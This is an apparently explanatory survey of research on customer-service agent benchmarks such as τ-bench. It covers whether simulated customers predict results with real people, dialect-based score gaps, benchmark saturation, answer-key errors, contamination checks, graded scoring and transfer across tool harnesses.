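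## Do simulated users predict results with real people?

A benchmark can give misleading results if its simulated customers don't act like real ones, even when its answer keys and graders are correct. The error counts in τ²-bench measured how often the simulated customer departed from its instructions, but a simulated customer may follow its instructions perfectly and still not act like a real person.

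Researchers can test separately whether a simulated user sounds human and whether it behaves like the people it represents, for example by revealing information at the same point and objecting to the same mistakes. For a benchmark, the most important test is whether agents get the same scores with simulated users as with real people, or at least the same ranking.

### A convincing customer can be a poor test

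*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) used a language model to rate how realistic the users were in a large set of dialogues. Users played by the open model Qwen3-32B averaged 0.766 out of 1, while users in dialogues written by people averaged 0.610, even after the researchers removed one-line dialogues. The two sets also differed in length, assistant and tools, so the users explain only part of the gap. But a model that rates simulated users as more realistic than human-written ones is probably giving higher scores to fluent, cooperative writing.

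The judge also seemed to tolerate vague messages, which contain fewer details that could be wrong. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B received almost the same overall score as simulated users (0.858 and 0.862), although 43% of GPT-4o-mini's messages mentioned nothing specific, such as a team's name, compared with 19% of Qwen's.

A simulated user can sound natural and still fail to tell a good agent from a bad one. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user that asked two agents for a YouTube channel name, description, logo and banner. The image generator failed for both agents. One agent drew the logo and banner in code and delivered the files, while the other delivered only prompts to paste into a different image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", which a real customer probably wouldn't have done. A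 ranking based on the simulated user's reactions would miss the difference between the agents.

### The same retail tasks with people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about scores directly by putting people in the simulated customer's place. They used 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks and recruited about 340 participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant received written instructions for four tasks, with names and personality descriptions removed, and chatted with the agent, which was always gpt-4o. τ-bench's usual grader scored the results.

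The researchers chose tasks of varying difficulty. They ran each retail task five times with gpt-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each possible success rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

Their main measure adapts calibration error from stated confidence to success rates:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|$$

Here $s_i^{\text{human}}$ and $s_i^{\text{sim}}$ are the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of the conversations with people at that level. The error is 0 if the two rates match at every level. Overestimates at one level can't cancel underestimates at another.

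The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants, and the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. The simulated average was 50.0% because the researchers had picked the same number of tasks from each level of simulated success. The two averages were only about 5 points apart, but the gaps at individual levels were much larger. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it never succeeded with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

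A published score depends on which model plays the customer. In a separate experiment on all 115 retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model. Averaged over three runs, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with gpt-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap of almost 9 points between the two Claude models is too large to be mostly chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing a customer, or its training data may have included τ-bench's tasks.

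Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated customers. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged the agent to be at fault in 48.9% of those with simulated customers, but only 24.5% of those with people. They judged the user to be at fault in 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. Some of the users' failures reflect ordinary human ambiguity, which agents have to handle. But the participants were acting out someone else's wishes and could overlook a condition on the instruction sheet. Real customers can be unclear or change their minds, but they rarely forget what they wanted to buy. The success rate with people in this study may therefore be lower than it would be with real customers.

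### How much of the error is regression to the mean?

An agent with a 14% chance of solving a task will fail it five times in a row almost half the time. A group of tasks selected because they scored 0% over five runs will therefore include some that the agent can sometimes solve, and the group's average score will probably rise in any later test, whoever plays the customer. This effect is called regression to the mean.

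Seshadri and colleagues used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and to calculate the simulated scores, so the simulated success rate at the hardest level is 0% by construction. Fresh simulated runs of the chosen tasks would have removed this problem, but they don't report any with the original prompt.

As a rough calculation, if the tasks' true success rates with simulated customers are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a task with $c$ successes in five runs has an expected true rate of $(c+1)/7$. This is about 14% for tasks that never succeeded, so regression to the mean would account for almost half of the 30.8-point gap. Across all six levels, from zero to five successes, the expected calibration error between the old runs and fresh runs with the same simulated customer would be at least 8.6 points. That is more than half of the 15.1 points that the study found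 between simulated customers and people.

A later experiment in the paper fits this explanation. The researchers told the simulated customer to use polite phrases sparingly and reran the 18 tasks, and 11 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They conclude that the difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But under the assumption above, repeating the five runs with the old prompt would also move about 11 tasks.

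Regression to the mean doesn't explain everything. At the 60% level, the expected true rate is 57%, still far above the 39.0% with people. Some of that gap may be chance, since the level contains only three tasks. The safest conclusion is that simulated customers probably misjudge the difficulty of some tasks, but by less than the published error suggests.

### Differences between groups of users

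The comparison between groups of people is more robust because it doesn't depend on the simulated scores. All groups did tasks from the same set with the same agent:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
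| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point gap between the two US groups remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, where the two groups' figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

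The agent took the right action with a wrong detail in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the other group. Simple statistics would not have revealed a problem, since both groups wrote about 12.5 words per message in conversations of about 15 turns.

The study can't show that dialect alone caused the gap. Participants reported their own dialect, and the researchers recruited only White speakers of Standard American English and only Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The two groups may also differ in ways the analysis didn't include. Still, a benchmark with one kind of simulated customer would hide a difference this large. An agent's single score would be closer to one group's experience than to the other's.

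### Customers who cooperate too much

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, between 451 US participants and 31 simulated users. The participants covered all 165 of τ-bench's original tasks, with three people per task. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching as high as 77.8%.

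Simulated customers were more polite than real people and wrote fewer short messages. When gpt-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. One participant who wanted to return an air purifier gave just a name and postcode, had to correct them after a failed identity check, and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". The simulated customer gave its details in a full sentence, said in advance that it didn't know the order number, and finished in three turns, compared with the participant's eight.

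Simulated and human customers differ most clearly when the agent makes a mistake. In one airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The human customer rejected it and wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. The simulated customer apologised, asked for help and told the agent to add three bags to the booking anyway. When a simulated customer accepts a mistake like this, the agent may never learn that it misunderstood the request.

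Zhou, Sun and colleagues compare such habits with a similarity score:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

$M$ is the simulated users' rate and $H$ is people's. For gpt-4o's politeness, this gives 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. The overall User-Sim Index averages four groups of these scores with two other scores, which measure how well the agent's results match and how closely the simulated users' ratings of the agent match people's. Groups of people score 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

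Simulated users matched real people more closely on the agent's results than on behaviour. The researchers used a calibration error like the one in *Lost in Simulation*, but sorted tasks by average success across all 31 simulated users, which removes much of the luck that affects a sort based on five runs. For 24 of the 31, the error was between 0.081 and 0.143. Groups of people differed from each other by 0.081, so some simulated users predicted the agent's results almost as well as another group of people would. However, people's results are noisier because each group did each task only once, so this comparison makes the simulated users look somewhat better than they are.

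Simulated users that behaved more like people didn't always predict results better. GPT-5.1 averaged 71.5 on the four behaviour scores, compared with 52.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its calibration error was twice as large (0.172 vs. 0.086). Many differences in style probably have little effect on whether an agent completes a task.

Participants also often disagreed with τ-bench's grader about whether a task had succeeded. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations the grader had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those it had passed. Some participants may not have noticed that a record was wrong, and the original tasks contain many faulty answer keys. Still, the disagreement means that the benchmark's score wouldn't measure customer satisfaction even if the simulated customer were perfect.

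### Giving information too early

A customer can also make a task easier by volunteering information. One simulated customer in the telecom tasks opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002," so the agent didn't have to ask for those details.

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, measured how often simulated customers depart from their instructions and what changes when they do. They ran 375 airline, retail, telecom and banking tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent and seven models as the customer. For each task, a language model turned the customer's private instructions into four to eight criteria, such as not giving a phone number before the agent asks. An episode counts as faithful only if the customer meets every criterion.

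The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% with GPT-5.4-mini as the simulated customer to 79.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a difference of 15.2 points. On retail tasks alone, the range was almost 30 points. The customer committed at least one violation in 24.4% of the successful episodes.

Premature disclosure was the most common fault, with 480 cases, but it hardly changed the success rate, which was 4.3 points lower on average when it occurred and slightly higher in the typical comparison. Pursuing the wrong goal occurred in only 134 cases but lowered the success rate by 51.5 points. A benchmark's developers would therefore probably notice from the scores that a simulated customer was pursuing the wrong goal, but overlook premature disclosure.

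Early disclosure still changes the test. In successful episodes with customers who disclosed information early, the agent made an average of 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions. The agent had the same 94.7% success rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini as telecom customers, but Sonnet followed its instructions fully in only 47.4% of episodes, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1-mini. The score with Sonnet is therefore weaker evidence than the score with GPT-4.1-mini that the agent can get information out of someone.

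Jain and Sandhu stress that these scores measure how well simulated users follow the benchmark's instructions, not how closely they resemble people. A real customer might well start with a name and phone number to save time, but in the air purifier example the human customer gave less information than the simulated one. Participants in the larger study also generally put a smaller share of their text into the first two messages than simulated users did. The best way to decide how much a simulated customer should volunteer is to look at real conversations from the business in question.

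The criteria also miss some faults. In 54 telecom episodes, the customer failed to make a required change to the phone, yet in 23 of these the customer still passed every criterion. In one conversation, the customer said it was switching off airplane mode but didn't call the tool to do so. The Claude model that graded the episodes had also written the criteria, and each task ran only once per customer.

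### Faults planted on purpose

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested existing measures of simulated users' realism. They damaged simulated users in ten ways and checked whether the scores fell. They used conversations in which people and agents make things together, such as web apps, games and designs. The user in these conversations judges a finished product, whereas a customer-service user waits for a change in a company's database.

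The experiment starts from a real conversation. A language model extracts a profile of the user, including the goal, requirements and writing style. A simulated user with this profile then talks to a new agent, once normally and once with one of these faults:

| Fault | What changes |
|---|---|
| Favouritism | The user excuses one particular agent's errors and praises it more |
| Lasting dissatisfaction | The user stays critical however good the work is |
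| Approving broken work | The user accepts results with errors or missing parts |
| Stopping early | The conversation ends after about half the usual number of messages |
| Front-loading | The user states all requirements in the first two messages |
| Wrong goal | The user asks for a plausible but different product |
| Missing requirements | The profile no longer contains the user's firm requirements |
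| Different style | The user writes, for example, formally instead of casually |
| Helping to debug | The user diagnoses problems and suggests fixes |
| Different language | The user switches language after the first message |

A set of measures counts as detecting a fault if at least one of its scores falls by a statistically reliable amount. Of the four existing sets the researchers adapted, those from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six faults, VISTA's detected five, and the behaviour index from Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none. That index, which counts words and phrases across whole groups of conversations, was built for customer service, and this result doesn't show that it fails there.

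None of the four measures detected favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. A simulated user that favours some agents keeps its goal, requirements and writing style, so a measure that examines one conversation at a time has little evidence of this. The favouritism appears only when someone compares how the user treats different agents. This may be the worst of the ten faults for a benchmark that ranks agents.

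Some scores rose when the user approved broken work. In comparisons between groups of normal conversations and groups in which every user had this fault, VISTA's best measure for this comparison gave the normal group the higher score only about 1% of the time. Users who accept everything are consistent and agreeable, and such measures can count those traits as quality.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose measuring simulated users at three levels:

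1. **Agent ranking.** A language model labels each user message by how the user reacts. Acceptances and a decision to stop count in the agent's favour, while corrections and rejections count against it. The resulting ranking is compared with one based on real users.
2. **Behaviour of the group.** This compares simulated and real users on the kinds of messages they write, their length, how they respond to errors, and how much of the information comes from the user.
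3. **Faithfulness to the individual.** This checks whether each simulated user keeps the original person's goal, requirements and style.

This set detected all ten faults, but the result is less impressive because the same researchers chose the faults and designed the measures. Some detections were also weak. Favouritism, for example, lowered the agreement between rankings by only 0.04. At a threshold that let through 5% of conversations with faults in the individual user, the best measure kept only 10% of normal simulated conversations. The measures are therefore better at showing that a group of simulated users has a problem than at picking out the bad conversations.

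Which simulated user scores higher can also depend on the level. The researchers scored six simulated users from 0 to 100 at each of the three levels. The one from τ²-bench got 82 for group behaviour, slightly more than SimulatorArena's 79, but only 33 for agent ranking, compared with SimulatorArena's 57.

### Attempts to improve simulated users

When Zhou, Sun and colleagues told a simulated user to act more like a person, it became more human in some ways but worse at predicting the agent's results. They used GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks and asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, and show uncertainty and frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, past people's 6%. The calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29. The four models in their study that had been trained to imitate users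 or human behaviour didn't close the gap with real people either.

Seshadri and colleagues got mixed results from similar changes. Limiting politeness reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India and raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. The researchers sorted the tasks again after each change, so chance could explain much of these differences.

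Another approach is to check each of the simulated user's messages before the agent sees it. ToolTurns does this in a benchmark of 2,620 problems, each with a vague first request and two follow-up requests. In one problem, the user first asks when a "big game" is, and mentions the Lakers and October only if the agent asks for details. Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the nine agents tested. It resolved 69.6% of requests, but resolved all three in only 39.8% of dialogues.

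Gholami and colleagues tested a system that checks each simulated user message before it is sent, using 1,272 messages. The system looks for eleven kinds of fault, such as repeating an earlier message or ignoring what the agent just wrote. If it finds one, another call to the same model rewrites the message. It rewrote 536 messages in the test. Using a separate set of fixed rules, the researchers counted 335 defects in the original versions and 197 in the rewritten ones, a 41.2% reduction.

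In a blind human comparison of 120 pairs of messages, the rewritten message was preferred in 63.3%. Rewriting helped in 26 of 34 cases where the simulated user had ignored the context, but in only 5 of 19 where the checker had found the message too long. When formulaic wording was the only fault the checker found, the rewritten message did no better than chance. Scores for whole dialogues rose only from 0.862 to 0.871, partly because most messages were unchanged.

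*EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents work from first-person videos, uses a similar method. One model writes the simulated customer's reply, another rejects it if it fails any of four criteria, and a third tracks progress. This raised the share of conversations in which the customer made no mistakes from 89.4% to 97.7% with Qwen3.5 and from 94.0% to 96.8% with GPT-5.6-luna. Some improvement is to be expected because the score uses much the same criteria as the check.

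Checking the simulated customer's messages is worthwhile because it prevents agents from failing through no fault of their own. But it makes the customer more coherent, and real people aren't always coherent. A checker that removes repetition would remove behavior like that of the customer who wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. Ordinary simulation also underrepresents customers who press an agent to break a rule, and repairing individual messages won't produce them.

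### The case for simulation

Simulated users cost little and save participants' time. In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, simulating the customer cost between $0.006 and $0.18 per conversation, or between about $2.40 and $70 for all 375 tasks. Seshadri and colleagues expected people to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, one pass through 375 tasks would take almost 60 hours of participants' time, and a developer would have to repeat this for every agent and every trial. More expensive models don't necessarily simulate customers better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most expensive of the seven models, but Gemma-31B followed its instructions more faithfully at a tenth of the cost.

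Simulations are also easier to repeat than tests with people. A developer can run the same simulated customer against last month's agent and today's, as long as the model playing the customer is still available. A second group of people will differ from the first, and a person can't do the same task 20 times as if it were new. Measuring pass^k with people would therefore be very difficult.

Simulated users may rank agents correctly even when the scores are wrong. If a simulated customer raises every agent's score by 10 points, the order stays the same. The order can change if some agents benefit more than others. Suppose agent A succeeds with 64% of people and agent B with 60%, because A is better at asking for missing details. A simulated customer who volunteers every detail might raise A to 72% and B to 74%, reversing their order.

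Some evidence suggests that simulated users rank agents similarly to real people, but little of it concerns customer service. *MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how humanlike simulated users seem, reports that SimulatorArena found a strong correlation between rankings from simulated users and from human judges on two narrow kinds of task, maths tutoring and writing documents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared rankings of nine agents that make apps, designs and similar products. The best simulated user put 30 of the 36 possible pairs of agents in the same order as real users did (a Kendall correlation of 0.67), whereas guessing would match about 18. The team's own simulated user, based on Claude Sonnet 5, matched 26 pairs (0.44). The same language model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so a bias in its labels could inflate the agreement between the rankings.

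This suggests that simulated users can separate a strong agent from a weak one but are less reliable for comparing agents that perform similarly. Whether this holds for τ-bench is an open question. *Lost in Simulation* and the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues each tested people with only one agent, so neither can show whether people would rank several agents in the same order as simulated users do.

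To check whether simulated users predict results with real people, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the agents' ranking holds. A company choosing between two agents could do this with its own customers, so that the test includes their dialects, habits and impatience.

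## Why a benchmark stops separating the best agents

Five leading models have published scores between 98.0% and 99.3% on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. The gap between the first and the fifth is about one and a half tasks out of 114, too small to help a company choose between them. A benchmark in this state is saturated, meaning its scores no longer separate the strongest agents. A benchmark can saturate even when the top scores are well below 100%.

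Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, $s_1$ and $s_5$, with the gap that chance could produce on a test with $n$ tasks:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\big(s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)\big)/\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

An index $S$ near 1 means the top five scores differ by no more than noise, and an index near 0 means they are clearly apart. The five telecom scores give 0.93. On τ-bench's original airline tasks, the five best models in Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* ranking scored between 48% and 56%, which gives 0.91. By this measure the two tests are about equally saturated, although even the best airline agents failed 44% of the tasks.

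Akhtar and colleagues call a tie among the top models "stagnation" unless their scores are close to the highest achievable score. That score is often unknown. A best score of 56% looks like stagnation if 100% is achievable, but less so if wrong answer keys limit agents to about 70%, as Cuadron and colleagues estimated for these tasks.

The index also depends on a debatable choice to use the square root of $n$, which treats a test of 114 tasks as if it had 11. With the full number of tasks, the telecom index falls to 0.48 and the airline index to 0.52. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root so that very large benchmarks don't look unsaturated merely because of their size. The choice hardly changes how benchmarks rank, but only 18% of them stay in the same category on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high". The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for declaring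 one of them saturated.

Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. The share was 43% among those less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, but that partly results from how the index is calculated. Keeping the test tasks secret made no detectable difference, but only four benchmarks did so, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

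### Top scores since 2024

These are some of the highest published scores on the three kinds of customer-service task:

| Date | Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | gpt-4o | 61.2% | 35.2% | – |
| First half of 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.2% | 56.0% | 49% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 81.1% | 62.0% | 96.7% |
| January 2026 | LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | – | 76.5% | 99.3% |
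| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | – | 99.3% |

The retail and airline scores in the first two rows come from the original τ-bench, and all other scores come from τ²-bench. The GPT-5 figures are from *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), a paper by the makers of a competing system. The LongCat figures are from LLM Stats' compilations *Tau2 Airline* and *Tau2 Telecom*.

Scores rose fastest on Telecom. GPT-5 reached 96.7% two months after the benchmark's release, while the best other model in the same paper's comparison scored 65.8%, so a single model removed most of the room for improvement. Retail scores have stalled at a lower level. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 still led AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, another compilation, with 91.9%.

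Three kinds of change make it risky to read the table as one continuous series:

- **Prompts.** LLM Stats lists GPT-5.4 at 98.9% on telecom, while OpenAI reported 92.8% for the same model with the benchmark's original prompts. That gap is more than four times as large as the one between the five leading models.
- **The simulated user.** τ-bench's first results used GPT-4 as the customer and τ²-bench's used gpt-4.1. Steel.dev's *tau bench*, an unofficial ranking, includes a 63.2% for GLM-5 with GPT-5.2 as the customer. It places this score below the 67.8% that Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3 Flash from its own tests, so the order of the two may reflect the setups more than the models.
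- **The tasks.** Anthropic's corrections to the airline tasks raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by almost 18 points.

People also lose track of benchmark versions when they copy scores. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* lists τ-bench and τ²-bench separately, but six of its models have identical retail and airline scores on both, evidently because someone entered the results of one version twice.

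Sierra responded with a public leaderboard. According to the *𝜏-Bench leaderboard*, developers rarely publish their prompts, settings and compute budgets, so each entry links to these details. Sierra marks a result as verified only if the submission includes the full record of every conversation.

To separate the leading models better, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the telecom tasks in its index of model intelligence with τ³-bench's banking tasks in June 2026. It replaced the banking tasks too in September. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for version 5.0.1 of the index, none of them from the τ-bench family.

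### Telling the causes apart

The best agents' scores can bunch together because the agents have mastered the tasks or because something is wrong with the test. The two explanations lead to different predictions, so a developer can check each one separately.

Real improvement should carry over to tasks the agents haven't seen. This is easy to check for telecom, because its generator produced 2,285 tasks and the benchmark uses only 114. If the best agents also solve 99% of a few hundred of the unused tasks, they have learned how to repair these phones, not just how to pass the 114 tests.

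**Faulty answer keys** make strong agents fail the same tasks, so their scores bunch together below 100%. Another sign of faulty keys is a newer model unexpectedly scoring below an older one. On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 scored 48% in Princeton HAL's ranking, while the older o4-mini scored 56%. When Amazon corrected the tasks, a similar result for GPT-5 reversed.

**Exposure in training data** is harder to detect because outsiders can't read a developer's training data. τ-bench's tasks and answer keys have been public since 2024, so a model may have seen them in training and remember them. In December 2025, the Princeton group removed one type of agent from *TAU-bench Airline* because of a simpler kind of leak, in which the file of worked examples in the agent's prompt contained tasks from the test. Anyone could have found this leak by reading the file.

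Evaluators can check whether a model is remembering answers by changing the names, order numbers and prices in existing tasks, recalculating the answer keys, and seeing whether scores fall. The new tasks are about as hard as the old ones, so a large drop would suggest that it had been. Transcripts may also contain evidence, because an agent that looks up the right order before the customer or any tool has supplied its number must have got the number from somewhere else.

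That check would not detect **training on similar generated tasks**. APIGen-MT, for instance, generates training conversations in τ-bench's shop and airline. A model trained on them learns the shop's tools and rules without seeing any test tasks, and it will do just as well when the names and prices change. Detecting this requires testing the model in a new shop with different tools and rules. If training adds 20 points in the old shop and 5 in the new one, most of the gain is specific to the benchmark. A company may reasonably train an agent on its own systems in this way, but the score is weak evidence of how the agent would do at another company.

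**Too few tasks** is the easiest cause to check, because it needs only arithmetic. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an agent that succeeds 98% of the time from one that succeeds 99% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.99 \times 0.01}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

tasks. τ³-bench has 375 in four domains, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench*. Comparing two agents task by task reduces the number needed, but rarely enough to make 114 sufficient for such a small gap. All 2,285 generated telecom tasks would come close.

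### Differences that pass/fail grading discards

Even with enough tasks, a grader that returns only pass or fail can't distinguish an excellent solution from a barely acceptable one. Dong, Zhan and Hu studied this in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) by rescoring published runs from eight benchmarks for software, data-science and computer-use agents, and found two separate problems.

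One reason is that scoring each task only as pass or fail is too coarse. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, the top ten agents each solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks, and no two of them differed significantly. They still had room to improve, since none of the ten solved the other 9% of tasks that remained after combining their results. Neighbours in the ranking were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, but stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted solutions. Removing the rejected solutions from the scores reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of neighbours with different scores. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours was essentially noise.

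The other problem is that a capped score hides differences above the cap. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which a program earns more points the better it solves the problem. Dong and colleagues grouped the top ten models into tiers, sets of models that the test can't separate. The contest scores gave three tiers. When they instead counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, all ten models fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs beat that contestant, and pass/fail grading doesn't record by how much. Partial credit for runs below the contestant's level didn't help, because the missing information was about runs above it.

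Raising the pass threshold isn't a good solution either, because a single threshold separates only models whose ability is close to it. Requiring a run to match the contest winner split the newer models into two tiers, but 89% of the older models then scored zero on every task.

Dong and colleagues therefore propose a graded score:

$$s = G \cdot \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

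$G$ is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 otherwise. $J$ is a quantity such as running time, $J_{\text{base}}$ is its value at a weak starting point, and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is its value for a strong reference solution.

In one task from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. With made-up times, say that the original query takes 8 seconds and the reference solution takes 2. Four agents might then score as follows:

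| Agent's query | Calculation | Graded score | Pass/fail at 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4 seconds | log(4/8) / log(2/8) | 0.5 | Fail |
| Correct, 2 seconds | log(2/8) / log(2/8) | 1 | Pass |
| Correct, 0.5 seconds | log(0.5/8) / log(2/8) | 2 | Pass |
| Wrong results, 0.1 seconds | $G = 0$ | 0 | Fail |

The score is logarithmic, so each further fourfold speedup adds one point. The limit of 3 keeps one extreme result from dominating the average.

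The group also reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models and recorded the quantities that the tests normally discard. Three of the models were tied on pass/fail. On one task that all three always passed, Claude Opus 5's typical solution was 10.9 times as fast as the starting point, and the others' were 1.3 times as fast. Three trials per task are too few to give a reliable overall ranking yet.

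Graded scores don't always separate agents better than pass/fail grading. On MLE-bench, which uses data-science competitions, pass/fail grading separated the top ten agents into four tiers, while graded scores separated them into only three. The extra credit in graded scores helps mainly when many agents have passed the reference.

#### What could carry over to customer service

Most customer-service tasks have no quantity to improve, such as running time. A refund, for example, either goes to the right card or doesn't. Dong and colleagues examined 20 tasks from τ²-bench and found none in which the grader compares a quantity with a threshold, though with such a small sample, up to about 15% of the tasks could still be of that kind.

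Some tasks could be graded on a quantity, such as price. Instead of requiring the cheapest flight, the grader could accept any flight that meets the customer's conditions and give more credit for a lower price. This would distinguish an agent that overspends by $10 from one that overspends by $300. But scores would still saturate at the top, because no agent can find a flight cheaper than the cheapest one in the database.

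The customer's effort has more potential to separate the best agents. Two agents may both complete a return, one after three messages from the customer and the other after eight. But an agent can also reduce the count by skipping a confirmation that the policy requires, so $G$ would have to include rule-following.

Repeated trials may be the most practical way to get more information from pass/fail grading. In ThinkingBox, they separate Claude Opus 5 from GPT-5.4, even though the two have almost equal averages. This works only while agents still fail sometimes. When agents pass 99% of trials, even pass^k needs many tasks to show a difference.

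### Do high scores transfer to other businesses?

A benchmark can separate agents perfectly and still be narrow. τ²-bench covers one shop, one airline and one phone company, with fixed tools and rules, so its scores may not predict how well an agent would do at a company in another industry.

Comparing benchmarks gives a rough answer. These are three of the models in *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling*:

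| Model | τ²-bench telecom | Berkeley multi-turn, basic category | ACEBench, agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 33.5% | 32.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 65.8% | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| o4-mini | 46.5% | 53.0% | 60.0% |

GPT-5 is far ahead on telecom but far behind on the other two tests of tool use. Across the paper's seven general-purpose models, the rankings on telecom and on the Berkeley test are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.1. Without GPT-5, the correlation rises to about 0.7, so GPT-5 accounts for most of the apparent failure to transfer. Its low Berkeley score may also reflect the grading more than its ability, since that test penalises models that ask questions.

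A better experiment changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) does this by varying the set of tools. The benchmark has 802 office and computer tasks from two existing collections, without a simulated customer. The "harness" in its name is everything around the model that it can use, which here means tools, written procedures called skills, and specialist agents to which a lead agent can delegate work.

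The harness gains tools in three to six stages, starting with the most commonly needed, and keeps them all. Each task enters at the first stage where everything it requires is available. At every later stage, an agent with no memory of earlier runs attempts the task again. The model and the tasks stay the same, so apart from chance, any drop in performance must come from having more tools to choose from.

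These are the results with GPT-5. The arrows compare a harness with only what each task needs with the complete one, and the last column is the largest average loss on earlier tasks as the harness grew:

| What grows | Success on enterprise tasks | Success on *Agents' Last Exam* tasks | Largest relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 26.0% → 30.2% | 11.6% → 12.2% | 5.3% |
| Skills | 18.9% → 18.9% | 7.4% → 8.3% | 4.0% |
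| Specialist agents | 6.5% → 8.8% | 5.3% → 4.2% | 34.7% |

(The losses come from the paper's summary table. Its opening figure shows larger drops of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%, possibly because it picks out individual cases instead of averages.)

Ke and colleagues conclude that agents can lose tasks they used to solve just because their harness has grown. The 34.7% figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears. It comes from a set of 63 tasks of which the agent solved only about 5%, or roughly three, so losing even one changes the figure a lot. On the enterprise tasks, the agent succeeded more often with the full set of specialists than with only the necessary ones.

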